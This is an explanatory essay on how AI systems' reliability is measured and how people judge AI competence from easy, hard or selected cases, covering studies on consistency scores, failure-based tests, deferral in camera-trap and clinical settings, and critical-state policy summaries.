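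Their measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate agent has 80% accuracy and an average consistency of 0.85. The least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.80, mostly because it fails so regularly. A high consistency score is therefore evidence of competence only if the agent is also accurate.

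Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy across models released over 24 months. Their original formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The general finding held after they corrected the error. But the tracker averages over all the tasks in each set, so it can't show how often agents fail on the easiest ones.

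Medical educators found a similar problem when they tested twelve language models for automating assessment. *Beyond accuracy* reports that several models were flawless whenever they finished but failed completely on at least one of three runs. Leaving out the failed runs would have made these models look nearly perfect. This is also a selection effect, but it makes a system look better than it is.

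### How a clear trend can hide failures on easy cases

A system's average success can fall smoothly as cases get harder even if it does badly on a small group of easy ones. Suppose 5% of easy cases contain something the system handles poorly, such as an unusual date format. It gets 20% of those right and 99.9% of the other easy cases, so its accuracy on easy cases is about 96%. If it gets 60% of hard cases right, a graph of its results will slope down as the single-ability model predicts, yet about 98% of its errors on easy cases come from that small group.

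Failures like these are systematic, as with the models that named the first event when asked for the second. Other failures are closer to random, and the same system may succeed on a second run. An operator can catch many random failures by running a case several times and comparing the answers, but that wouldn't have caught Jev's mistake on the adapted problem, since all 500 answers agreed.

Small changes in a request can also lower a model's accuracy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that measures how well a model handles closely related versions of a request. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%. A test with only one version of each request would have made the two models look much more alike than they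 were.

The single-ability model could still be right if these questions look easy to people but are hard for AI systems. The failures would then fall at the hard end of a scale of difficulty for AI. But a researcher would have to test the system on an easy-looking question to learn that it was hard, so results on hard cases still couldn't replace results on easy ones. A common scale for all AI systems doesn't fully solve the problem either, because three systems in the study by Vendrow and colleagues failed the question about which event came second, while others answered it easily.

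### Tests built from a system's failures

Some researchers build a test entirely from questions that an AI system got wrong. Typically, they pay people to write questions while watching a model's answers in real time, and keep only the ones it gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that scores on such a test reveal almost nothing about how capable a system is. Suppose a model makes one error in every 1,000 questions. With enough effort, people could still collect 200 of its errors, and it would score 0% on the resulting test. Similar models would probably do very badly too.

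Bowman points out that a careful person could also score 0% on a test built from selected cases. People who label language data often disagree on matters of judgement, so any individual will sometimes differ from the majority, and a test could include only those disagreements. The experiments in which participants see four AI errors in ten cases are a milder version of this kind of selection.

Choosing questions that models fail also brings in faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 30 of the 300 SVAMP problems they checked (10%), and these caused about 77% of the average model's errors. A test built from such a model's mistakes on SVAMP would therefore consist mostly of faulty questions. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) similarly criticizes tasks that are hard only because the instructions leave something out. Some very hard tasks become very easy once somebody fixes a bug in them.

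Tests like these do find real faults, and Bowman accepts that they can help researchers understand a model's limits. A random sample of easy questions might miss a rare fault. Vendrow and colleagues discovered the problem with the order of events from a single question that several models had failed. They then generated new questions of the same form, which gave a fair estimate of how often each model failed on questions of that kind.

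Bowman leaves open the separate question of whether failure-based tests are good for comparing systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that much of the difference between leading systems' scores comes from the hardest questions, because all of those systems get the others right. But if researchers chose the questions because one model failed them, that model starts at a disadvantage. A rival that makes more mistakes overall could easily score higher because its mistakes are on different questions.

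Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should name the kind of model that failed, say whether it is much weaker than the best available, and say whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The comparison with the best available model matters because AI improves quickly. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one set of pronoun questions, while the later DeBERTa got 96% right. The same caution applies to the errors Vendrow and colleagues found in models from January 2025, though their test was not designed to trick any model. The researchers drew random samples from the larger sets and then cleaned them.

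### From test questions to everyday work

Even a clean set of easy questions isn't a sample of what people ask an AI system to do. Zhou and colleagues phrased the questions for each task in 15 natural ways, but acknowledge that they didn't know how often people make such requests in real use. Errors on questions about the order of events could be trivial for a coding assistant but serious for a system that summarises medical histories.

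*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents also depend on which tasks researchers choose, not only on how many are difficult. One agent may seem more capable in general because it is particularly suited to the tasks in the test.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether people check its work. Princeton researchers suggest that moderate reliability may be acceptable in a coding assistant whose output people review, but that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures is unacceptable in an agent that handles customer service alone. The most common violations they found in customer service were incorrect charges and refunds. Charges and refunds are routine transactions, and an agent's ability to solve harder problems doesn't help a customer who receives the wrong refund.

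Tests of easy questions are usually too small to establish very high reliability. Some of the sets that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned have as few as 100 questions. A system with a perfect score on 100 questions could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that a system gets fewer than one routine case in 1,000 wrong, an operator would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen routine cases from the system's real work and find no errors.

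## Experiments on what people infer from easy and hard results

Hardly any users of an AI system have checked 3,000 of its routine decisions, and most form an opinion from a handful of results. Several experiments have tested how much that opinion depends on whether the system succeeded or failed at something easy. In most of them, "easy" and "hard" mean easy or hard for people.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

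Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants look for targets using an automated aid that sometimes erred. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid had erred on easy trials distrusted it more on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more often, than participants whose aid had erred only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

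The distrust made participants readier to report a target and worsened their overall performance. An aid that misses an obvious target may still be useful for faint ones, where people need more help, but these participants applied what they had learned on easy trials to difficult ones. Someone who sees only hard cases has to reason from hard cases to easy ones instead.

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, use attribution theory, a psychological account of how people decide what caused an outcome, to explain why people react more strongly to errors on easy tasks. People expect a failure to happen again if they attribute it to a lasting cause, and are more forgiving if they attribute it to passing circumstances. Difficulty is an obvious explanation for a failure on a hard task, so people are more likely to blame the system when it fails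 at an easy one.

Candrian and Scherer suggest, as one remedy after an error, pointing out that the task was complex. If that works, telling participants that every case in a study was hard may also make them more forgiving. They also found that people reacted more favourably to an error when researchers called the system "AI" rather than "algorithmic". Reactions to an automated aid in 2006 may therefore be a poor guide to reactions to a chatbot today.

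### Beliefs before and after a single result

Dreyfuss and Raux tested these inferences using the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which failed about one in five mathematics problems whether people found them easy or hard. The 414 multiple-choice problems came from TIMSS, an international school test, and ranged from fourth grade to high school. Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adult online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, against 67% for the average person.

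The first group had 222 participants. A second group of 911 then predicted how either a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT had done. Each of the 911 tried to solve ten problems and gave a percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. The average prediction was 64% for the person and 80% for ChatGPT.

Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest. Its real success rate was roughly the same throughout, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and they write it as:

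perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0, where people judge correctly what is hard for the AI, to 1, where they assume that exactly the same things are hard for it as for them. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people combine a vague impression of what is hard for an AI with what they know about human difficulty. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error, because it may be a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about the system.

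For every extra percentage point of human difficulty, participants' predictions fell by about 0.66 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Part of this gap may come from the belief that AI is better at mathematics in general, which leaves less room for predictions to fall. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions for a person fell by only 0.35 points, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that participants projected only half of human difficulty onto the AI.

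To see how people change their minds, Dreyfuss and Raux asked each participant for a prediction about one more problem, showed them a success or failure on a different problem, and asked for the prediction again. The different problem was either very easy or very hard for people. In this part of the experiment, 231 participants judged a person and 809 judged ChatGPT.

Predictions rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell less after a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux estimated that for each additional percentage point of people who had failed a problem, predictions rose 0.16 points more if ChatGPT solved it and fell 0.08 points less if ChatGPT failed it. On average, 7% of people had failed the easy problems that ChatGPT solved and 87% had failed the hard ones, so by this estimate a hard success raised predictions about 13 points more than an easy one.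 The gap in difficulty was smaller for the problems ChatGPT failed, and a hard failure lowered predictions about five points less than an easy one.

However, participants revised predictions only about hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux drew these problems from a pool of ten of the hardest, because predictions about easy problems were already close to 100% and had little room to rise. The experiment therefore shows that success on one hard problem makes people expect success on another, but not how success or failure on a hard problem affects their beliefs about routine competence.

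This choice also makes it harder to say why successes on hard problems had such a large effect. Participants may have concluded that ChatGPT was more able in general, or just thought that one hard problem resembled another. Dreyfuss and Raux mention both possibilities. Only the first would lead people to expect better performance on easy problems too.

### Errors that look unreasonable

People also distinguish errors that a person might have made from errors that seem bizarre. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question.

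If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first is a more understandable mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs like this, in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in two ways. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. Dreyfuss and Raux kept five pairs whose answers were about equally useless but differed clearly in how reasonable the mistake was.

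In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were more reasonable mistakes for 451 of the parents and less reasonable ones for the other 454. The less reasonable mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that saw less reasonable mistakes, 39% chose Dewey and 1.3% asked it a question within three weeks, compared with 49% and 3.3% in the other group.

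The groups can be fairly compared because both saw three good answers and two bad ones. But their levels of trust are not a fair measure of what parents would think of Dewey in ordinary use. Dreyfuss and Raux report that users rate a large majority of its answers as highly useful, whereas two of the five answers parents saw in the experiment were bad.

The experiment also varied how reasonable the errors looked, not how difficult the questions were, so it can't show whether parents would forgive a failure on a hard question. It does support the broader idea that people judge an AI's failures by human standards, and it shows that these judgments can change what people do as well as what they say.

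### What this predicts for a set of hard cases

The mathematics results suggest that people who see only hard cases will partly excuse failures and give extra credit for successes. The single-ability model introduced earlier shows how large the combined effect could be.

Suppose a participant thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong, with an ability of 2.4, or weak, with an ability of 0. She sees it get six cases right and four wrong. If she believes all ten cases are hard, with a difficulty of 2, each success favours the strong system by about 5 to 1 and each failure favours the weak one by 2.2 to 1. Together, the results favour the strong system by about 700 to 1. If she believes the cases are easy, with a difficulty of −2, the same score favours the weak system by about 4,700 to 1.

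Real participants don't calculate like this, and the exact odds depend on the two abilities in the example. But the score is the same in both versions, and her conclusion reverses because she assumes a different difficulty for the cases. If she thinks they were hard and that a single ability determines performance on both hard and easy cases, she should also expect the system to get about 99% of easy cases right.

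Whether the extra credit is a mistake depends on the system. For ChatGPT 3.5, a success on a problem that most people failed was no better evidence of general performance than a success on one that nearly everyone solved, so people were wrong to give it more weight. Some extra credit is justified for systems that succeed less often on tasks people find harder, as in most of the tests described in the previous section. Dreyfuss and Raux say they are not making a general claim about AI from their data on an old model.

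The prediction also assumes that participants can see that the cases are hard, as they could in the mathematics experiment because they had tried to solve the problems themselves. Researchers sometimes choose cases that are hard for the AI instead, and these can look trivial to a person, like the sentence about the pen and the coffee in the previous section. Participants would probably see a failure on that sentence as a failure on an easy case and judge the system harshly. So a system may look too good when it is tested on cases that are hard for people, and too bad when the cases are hard only for the AI.

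### An experiment in which difficulty made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks, but found no significant difference. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or another complication. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, choosing the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others.

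Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the instructions themselves. Each success earned $0.50. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Someone who cares only about her average winnings should therefore bid $0.50 times her estimated chance of success.

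More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen errors on hard tasks bid $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161). Difficulty didn't matter more when participants saw several errors instead of one.

This result conflicts less with the mathematics experiment than it first appears to. In the mathematics experiment, each participant saw one result before revising a prediction. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw results on the same ten tasks, so moving an error from a complex diagram to a simple one also turned a failure on the complex diagram into a success. That success makes the tool look better, which counteracts the bad impression left by the failure on the simple diagram.

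In the simplest single-ability formula, the two changes cancel exactly, so only the number of correct answers matters. In the example above, an easy failure and a hard success favour the weak system by about 2 to 1, and so do a hard failure and an easy success. A participant who reasoned by this formula and assumed that the same diagrams were hard for the tool as for people would therefore have had no reason to bid differently.

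The cancellation happens only when participants see both easy and hard tasks. When they see only hard cases, no easy results balance the hard ones, and their beliefs about difficulty can still make a large difference. The diagram experiment is therefore weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter in a hard-only study.

The same reasoning should apply to the first target-detection experiment if the two aids made equally many errors, yet participants there reacted more strongly to errors on easy targets, possibly because people can see when an aid misses an obvious target but may not notice when it misses a faint one. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a summary of the results, such as the percentage of errors, before they bid. The summary weighted every error equally, and participants may have based their bids on it without thinking much about which diagrams the errors involved.

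Anthis and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that people may accept a tool's unusual weaknesses if they can see them clearly, much as they accept that a calculator can't write a letter. The researchers had expected easy errors to make the tool seem unpredictable, and so less attractive to people who dislike risk. But the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, which made both patterns of error easy to spot.

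Even if participants learned the pattern, the average bid might not show it. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones. Two of the new diagrams were easier, two were harder and four were in between, so these changes could largely cancel out in her average bid.

The tasks also covered a narrow range of difficulty. A diagram with seven boxes and a fork takes longer to draw than a chain of three, but a careful person can draw either, so neither is really a hard case, and a failure on the complex diagram may not have seemed very excusable. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, almost everyone solved the easiest problems and most people failed the hardest.

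The experiment could also easily have missed a small effect, such as easy errors lowering bids by two cents more than hard ones. Anthis and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a difference of about five cents, but even two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents.

### Beliefs and behaviour

Bids only indirectly measure what people believe about an AI. If participants had cared only about average winnings, bids of $0.27 and $0.21 would mean that they expected success 54% and 42% of the time. The tool had succeeded in 90% and 50% of the demonstrations, so the expected rate fell by 12 points when the observed rate fell by 40. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions or been reluctant to risk money, and either would lower their bids whatever they thought of the tool.

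Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the same experiment how useful they found AI, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Both results are only suggestive, because the main test found no difference and the researchers ran several other tests.

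Earlier research on automation gives some reason to expect beliefs and behaviour to diverge. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, helped by an aid that was right in 28 of the 32 cases where a turn was needed. In both experiments, the correlation between participants' trust in the aid and how often they followed it was relatively low. The paper also describes an earlier analysis of many experiments, in which changes in an aid's reliability affected people's trust in it more than twice as strongly as their dependence on it.

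People may follow the aid more often on hard problems because they need more help, or less often because they notice that it makes more mistakes on them. Pharmer and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger, but in their second experiment participants followed the aid less often on harder problems. They attribute this to participants trusting the aid less because it was less reliable on those problems.

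Both effects are present in a study that uses only hard cases, and either may be weaker in routine work. If a person ignores an AI's advice on hard cases, we can't tell from that whether she would follow it on routine ones because she thinks it is reliable there, or ignore it because she doesn't need it.

### How widely people generalise

The experiments described so far cover one kind of task, but Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range. They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law, literature and logical puzzles.

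For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, gives people little reason to think a model can do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a language model called BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. As a result, beliefs changed more often in their data than they would have with random pairs.

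Wrong answers affected beliefs more often than right ones. When Vafa and colleagues applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted probability that people would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One of their examples fits the single-ability model well. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. Vafa and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't hold in every case.

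These results suggest that many participants who see only hard cases will keep their existing opinion about routine ones, particularly if the routine work looks unrelated to what they have seen. For AI systems, that opinion may be very favourable. Before seeing any results, the participants who judged ChatGPT expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest mathematics problems.

When people do generalise, they can be badly wrong. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, Meta's language model Llama-2 70B correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar of income a person would spend. This led participants to expect more of it on a simple arithmetic expression, which it got wrong. Someone who infers routine competence from success on harder questions could make the same mistake.

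Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predicted beliefs with the real performance of eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4's performance matched those beliefs best if people used a model whenever they thought it at least 50% likely to be right, but worst if they required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that stronger models can make people overconfident. However, the scores at 99% were very close, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from zero to one, and they depend on BERT's predictions of what people would believe.

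People may also generalise more freely about an AI than about another person. The trivia questions in the experiment by Kelly and colleagues covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. The researchers chose language models whose scores in each topic were close to those of the people they were compared with. Even after seeing the AI's scores, participants still assumed that its abilities in the four topics were much more closely related than a person's.

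Participants did learn something about the AI's ability in each topic, since a model with a separate perceived ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But Kelly and colleagues found that the estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average, which made them too low for its best topic and too high for its worst. If people also expect an AI's performance to be similar across levels of difficulty, they will be quicker to infer routine competence from hard cases for an AI than for a human expert. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared topics and not levels of difficulty.

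Some evidence also points in the other direction. When participants in the trivia experiment received no feedback and thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their estimates for another person but barely changed their estimates for the AI. They seem to have assumed that questions they found hard would also be hard for other people, but not necessarily for an AI. In the mathematics experiment, participants made about half as much allowance for a problem's difficulty when ChatGPT failed it as when a person did. People could therefore form different impressions of an AI and a human expert with the same record on the same hard cases, and might be less forgiving of the AI's failures.

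### The comparison that is still missing

Most of these experiments vary which results people see and measure how their opinions change. This can show that failing an easy case lowers opinions more than failing a hard one, but not how accurate people's opinions are when they have seen only hard cases. None of the experiments shows some participants only a decision-maker's hard cases, shows others a representative sample of its cases, and then asks both groups about its routine competence.

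People's reactions to a single result are also a poor guide to how they would react to a study with ten or 30 cases. Vafa and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, researchers could combine people's reactions to single answers to predict their reaction to several, but nobody had tested whether this works with the study's data. After ten hard cases, participants might have stopped making allowances for difficulty and counted the errors instead, as may have happened with the summary in the diagram experiment.

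Participants in these experiments also had little reason to think about how the researchers had chosen the results. A participant who knew that a researcher had deliberately picked four failures should learn less from them than one who thought they had come up by chance. Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Anthis and colleagues varied what participants knew about the selection; they varied only which results participants saw.

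## Experiments in which people see only selected decisions

Under deferral, an AI system decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a person, who therefore sees only a selection of its work. Participants in deferral experiments see the same kind of selection. Other researchers show people selected decisions to help them understand a system, usually picking moments when the choice of action matters most.

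### Images that an AI passed to people

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied deferral using photographs from the Serengeti. Motion-triggered cameras there take far more pictures than rangers and scientists can check, and about seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI model scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal. The system passed a picture to a person if the score fell within a range where the AI was less likely than a person to be right, and otherwise used the AI's answer.

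Bondi and colleagues set the range so that the AI would pass about 1% of the pictures to people, which they estimated would cut the human work from about 300 hours a month to three. Of about 150,000 test pictures, the AI passed on 1,297. It was right on 57.7% of those and on 97.8% of the rest, so its overall accuracy was about 97.5%. Someone who knew only its accuracy on the 1,297 pictures, and that they were about 1% of the total, could have concluded only that its overall accuracy was between 0.5% and 99.6%.

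The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 of the pictures that the AI had passed on because it was uncertain. They chose the 80 so that the AI was right on exactly half, which put its accuracy on the set more than 47 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

Participants had some evidence that the AI was better than this. Before the 80 pictures, they worked through ten practice examples with the AI's help, and the AI got nine right. Even that was slightly worse than usual, because an AI with 97.5% accuracy would get ten random pictures all right about three times in four.

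Each participant then judged whether each of the 80 pictures contained an animal. Twenty came with no message about the AI, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. Bondi and colleagues didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred on all 80.

Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note about deferral and 58.4% of the time when they saw no message. The averages in the paper imply about 59% with both the note and the prediction, and about 57% with the prediction alone. Bondi and colleagues think the note helped because participants took it as a sign that a picture was difficult, and so concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on each picture.

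The AI's predictions did harm because the wrong ones swayed participants more than the correct ones did. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The AI tended to make mistakes on pictures that people also found hard, so participants were close to guessing on those and easier to sway. Most participants already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its prediction could change few answers.

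This result depends on the balance of right and wrong predictions the researchers chose. With the AI right on half the pictures, showing its prediction lowers accuracy by about 1.8 points. If the two effects stayed the same and the AI were right on 57.7%, as it was on all the pictures it passed on, the drop would be about 0.7 points. Above 63%, showing the predictions would raise accuracy.

Because some pictures carried a note about deferral, participants could also easily conclude, mistakenly, that the AI was sure of its answer when a picture came with a prediction but no note. It would make sense to follow an AI that is right on 97.8% of the pictures it doesn't defer on, but on these pictures it did no better than a coin toss.

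The experiment can't show what participants came to think of the AI. After the practice examples, they were asked to describe its strengths and weaknesses, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports their answers or any measure of how competent they thought it was. We can make a rough guess by supposing that a participant judged the AI against her own answers. When participants saw no message, their answers matched the AI's hidden predictions on about 57% of the pictures. Someone who counted every disagreement as an AI error would therefore have underestimated its accuracy by about 40 points. A ranger who reviewed only deferred pictures for months might underestimate it by a similar amount.

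### Clinicians who knew when the AI abstained

A hospital AI system can withhold part of its advice on a patient and show the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of the condition's three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), which can occur in any combination.

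Every clinician treated three patients without the AI and six with it. The AI showed all its predictions to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld the predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the experiment tested how clinicians react to abstention, not how well an AI can detect its own mistakes.

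For the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own, 50% when they saw its predictions and 55% when it abstained. The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. However, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time when the AI abstained, against 31% when they worked alone, a statistically significant difference. Before seeing these patients, every clinician in the abstention group had confirmed that the AI could abstain whether it had predicted the condition to be present or absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken abstention as a sign that the condition was absent.

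The camera-trap study gives a more favourable picture of deferral messages, but Bondi and colleagues compared deferred pictures with and without a note, while Jabbour and colleagues compared abstention with having no AI at all. The clinicians also saw the AI's predictions about a patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the one it left out. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from one to four, against 1.17 without AI), which fits the idea that people treat deferral as a sign of difficulty.

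Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians both deferred and non-deferred cases. Half of the six patients had no withheld predictions, because the researchers thought it unrealistic for an AI to defer on every patient. The selection favoured the AI, which was right on about 10% of the 28 predictions it could withhold and 91% of the other 107, or about 74% overall. Clinicians in the abstention group therefore saw only the more accurate set. They knew that the AI sometimes abstained, but not what it would have predicted.

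We don't know whether this raised participants' opinion of the AI, because the questions at the end of the survey covered their experience with decision-support tools and their attitude to medical AI in general, but not the competence of this system. One of the two experiments hid most of the AI's successes and the other hid most of its errors, but neither reports what people concluded about the AI's competence.

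### Showing the decisions that matter most

The best evidence in favour of showing people selected decisions comes from research on systems that learn by trial and error to play games or drive. Such a system has a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, or state. It may pass through thousands of states in a few minutes, too many for anyone to review, and in most of them almost any action would do.

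Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the states where the choice of action matters a great deal. Many learning methods produce an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Huang and colleagues call a state critical when

(highest Q of any action) − (average Q over all actions) > t

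where t is a threshold they choose. If acting at random would be much worse than acting well, the difference is large. On an empty motorway it is close to zero, since the car can drift a little either way without consequence. When the car in front brakes hard, it is large.

Critical states aren't necessarily difficult. Stopping at a red light is critical, for example, but any competent driver does it. People who are shown high-stakes decisions may therefore see some routine ones, which they wouldn't see if the decisions were chosen for difficulty.

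Huang and colleagues first used Pong, a game in which players move paddles to return a ball, to test how people respond to such displays. They assigned 72 online participants to six groups. Five groups saw small sets of states that the policy supposedly treated as critical. One set was correct, and each of the others contained a different fault, such as a wrong action or a missing critical state. The sixth group saw no states and read only that "this policy wins in 95% of cases".

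Participants who saw a wrong action trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set, and were less willing to use it. Participants whose set lacked a critical state rated the policy about the same as those who saw the correct set, and showed only a weak tendency to take control more often. To notice the fault, they had to infer from the missing state that the policy would probably miss balls coming from one direction.

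Almost half of the participants who had watched the policy handle a critical situation correctly said they would still take over in a similar one. This group tended to take over less than the group that had read about the 95% win rate, but with about 12 people per group, this is weak evidence that examples reassure people more than a statistic does.

The main study, which used simulated motorway driving, compared showing people a policy's critical states with letting them watch it drive. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The longer-trained policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the less-trained one about once every 640, but the less-trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the longer-trained one had learned to handle. Sixty participants each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy,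 another watched each drive for a minute, and a third saw how each acted in random states.

Participants then said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states said they would be significantly more likely to take over from the less-trained policy than from the longer-trained one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction reliably. The critical-states group also tended to trust the longer-trained policy more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

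This is an impressive result for ten images, because crash counts would have been almost useless for telling the two policies apart. If crashes occur independently, it would typically take about 640,000 time steps of each policy, with more than 900 crashes each, for the difference between one crash in 700 steps and one in 640 to reach statistical significance. Many of the crashes were also unavoidable, because the car could steer but not brake and the surrounding traffic was slower.

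The study is less informative about whether participants trusted either policy by the right amount. Huang and colleagues defined appropriate trust as trusting the longer-trained policy more, so they tested whether participants ranked the two policies correctly. People who had seen critical states were also less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one. We can't tell whether that greater trust was justified, because the researchers didn't ask participants how often they expected each policy to crash.

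### Why a summary can rank systems without giving their failure rates

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a similar method for summarising a policy, Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS, which makes short video clips of the states where the values of the available actions differ most. Amir and Amir tested it on three Pacman agents trained for different lengths of time. Viewers judged the agents' relative performance better from these clips than from other kinds of summary.

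Clips of important moments are useful for this purpose because they leave out states where every action leads to nearly the same result. The harm a system does depends on how often each situation arises, how often the system fails in it and how much harm each failure does. Failures in the omitted states do almost no harm, so leaving those states out removes little of the difference between a good system and a bad one. Leaving out routine cases because they are easy is much riskier, since an error on an easy case can be very harmful.

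Huang and colleagues grouped the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each, to avoid ten near-identical images. The images don't show how often each situation arises. A situation that the car meets every minute and one that it meets once a year could each get one image. If the policy makes a mistake in one of the ten images, its failure rate in critical states could be far above or far below 10%.

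When summaries cover each system separately, viewers also have to compare the systems across different situations. In the driving study, the less-trained policy's critical states came from simpler traffic on average. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) instead picked states in which two agents disagreed about the best action. In their experiments, people were better at identifying the superior agent from these disagreements than from separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

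For decisions with one correct answer, simple arithmetic shows why disagreements are so useful. When two systems agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases contribute nothing to the gap between them. If d is the share of cases on which they disagree, then

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d × (A's accuracy on those cases − B's accuracy on those cases)

Suppose two decision-makers, A and B, give the same answer in 960 of 1,000 cases. In the 40 where they differ, A is right in 30 and B in 10. A is then exactly two percentage points more accurate than B, however many of the 960 they both got right. But if nobody has checked the 960, A's overall accuracy could be anything from 3% to 99%. The 40 cases are therefore enough for choosing the more accurate of the two, but they provide very little evidence about whether to use A at all.

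The formula gives the right ranking only if the viewer sees all the disagreements or a fair sample of them. It is only approximate for games and driving, because each action changes the situations that follow.

Many experiments on summaries ask participants to make comparisons. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), for example, participants ranked an agent's priorities after seeing either HIGHLIGHTS summaries or uniformly sampled states. Uniform sampling can reveal how often a system fails, but only if the sample is much larger. If a system fails in one state out of 100, ten random states will contain no failure about 90% of the time.

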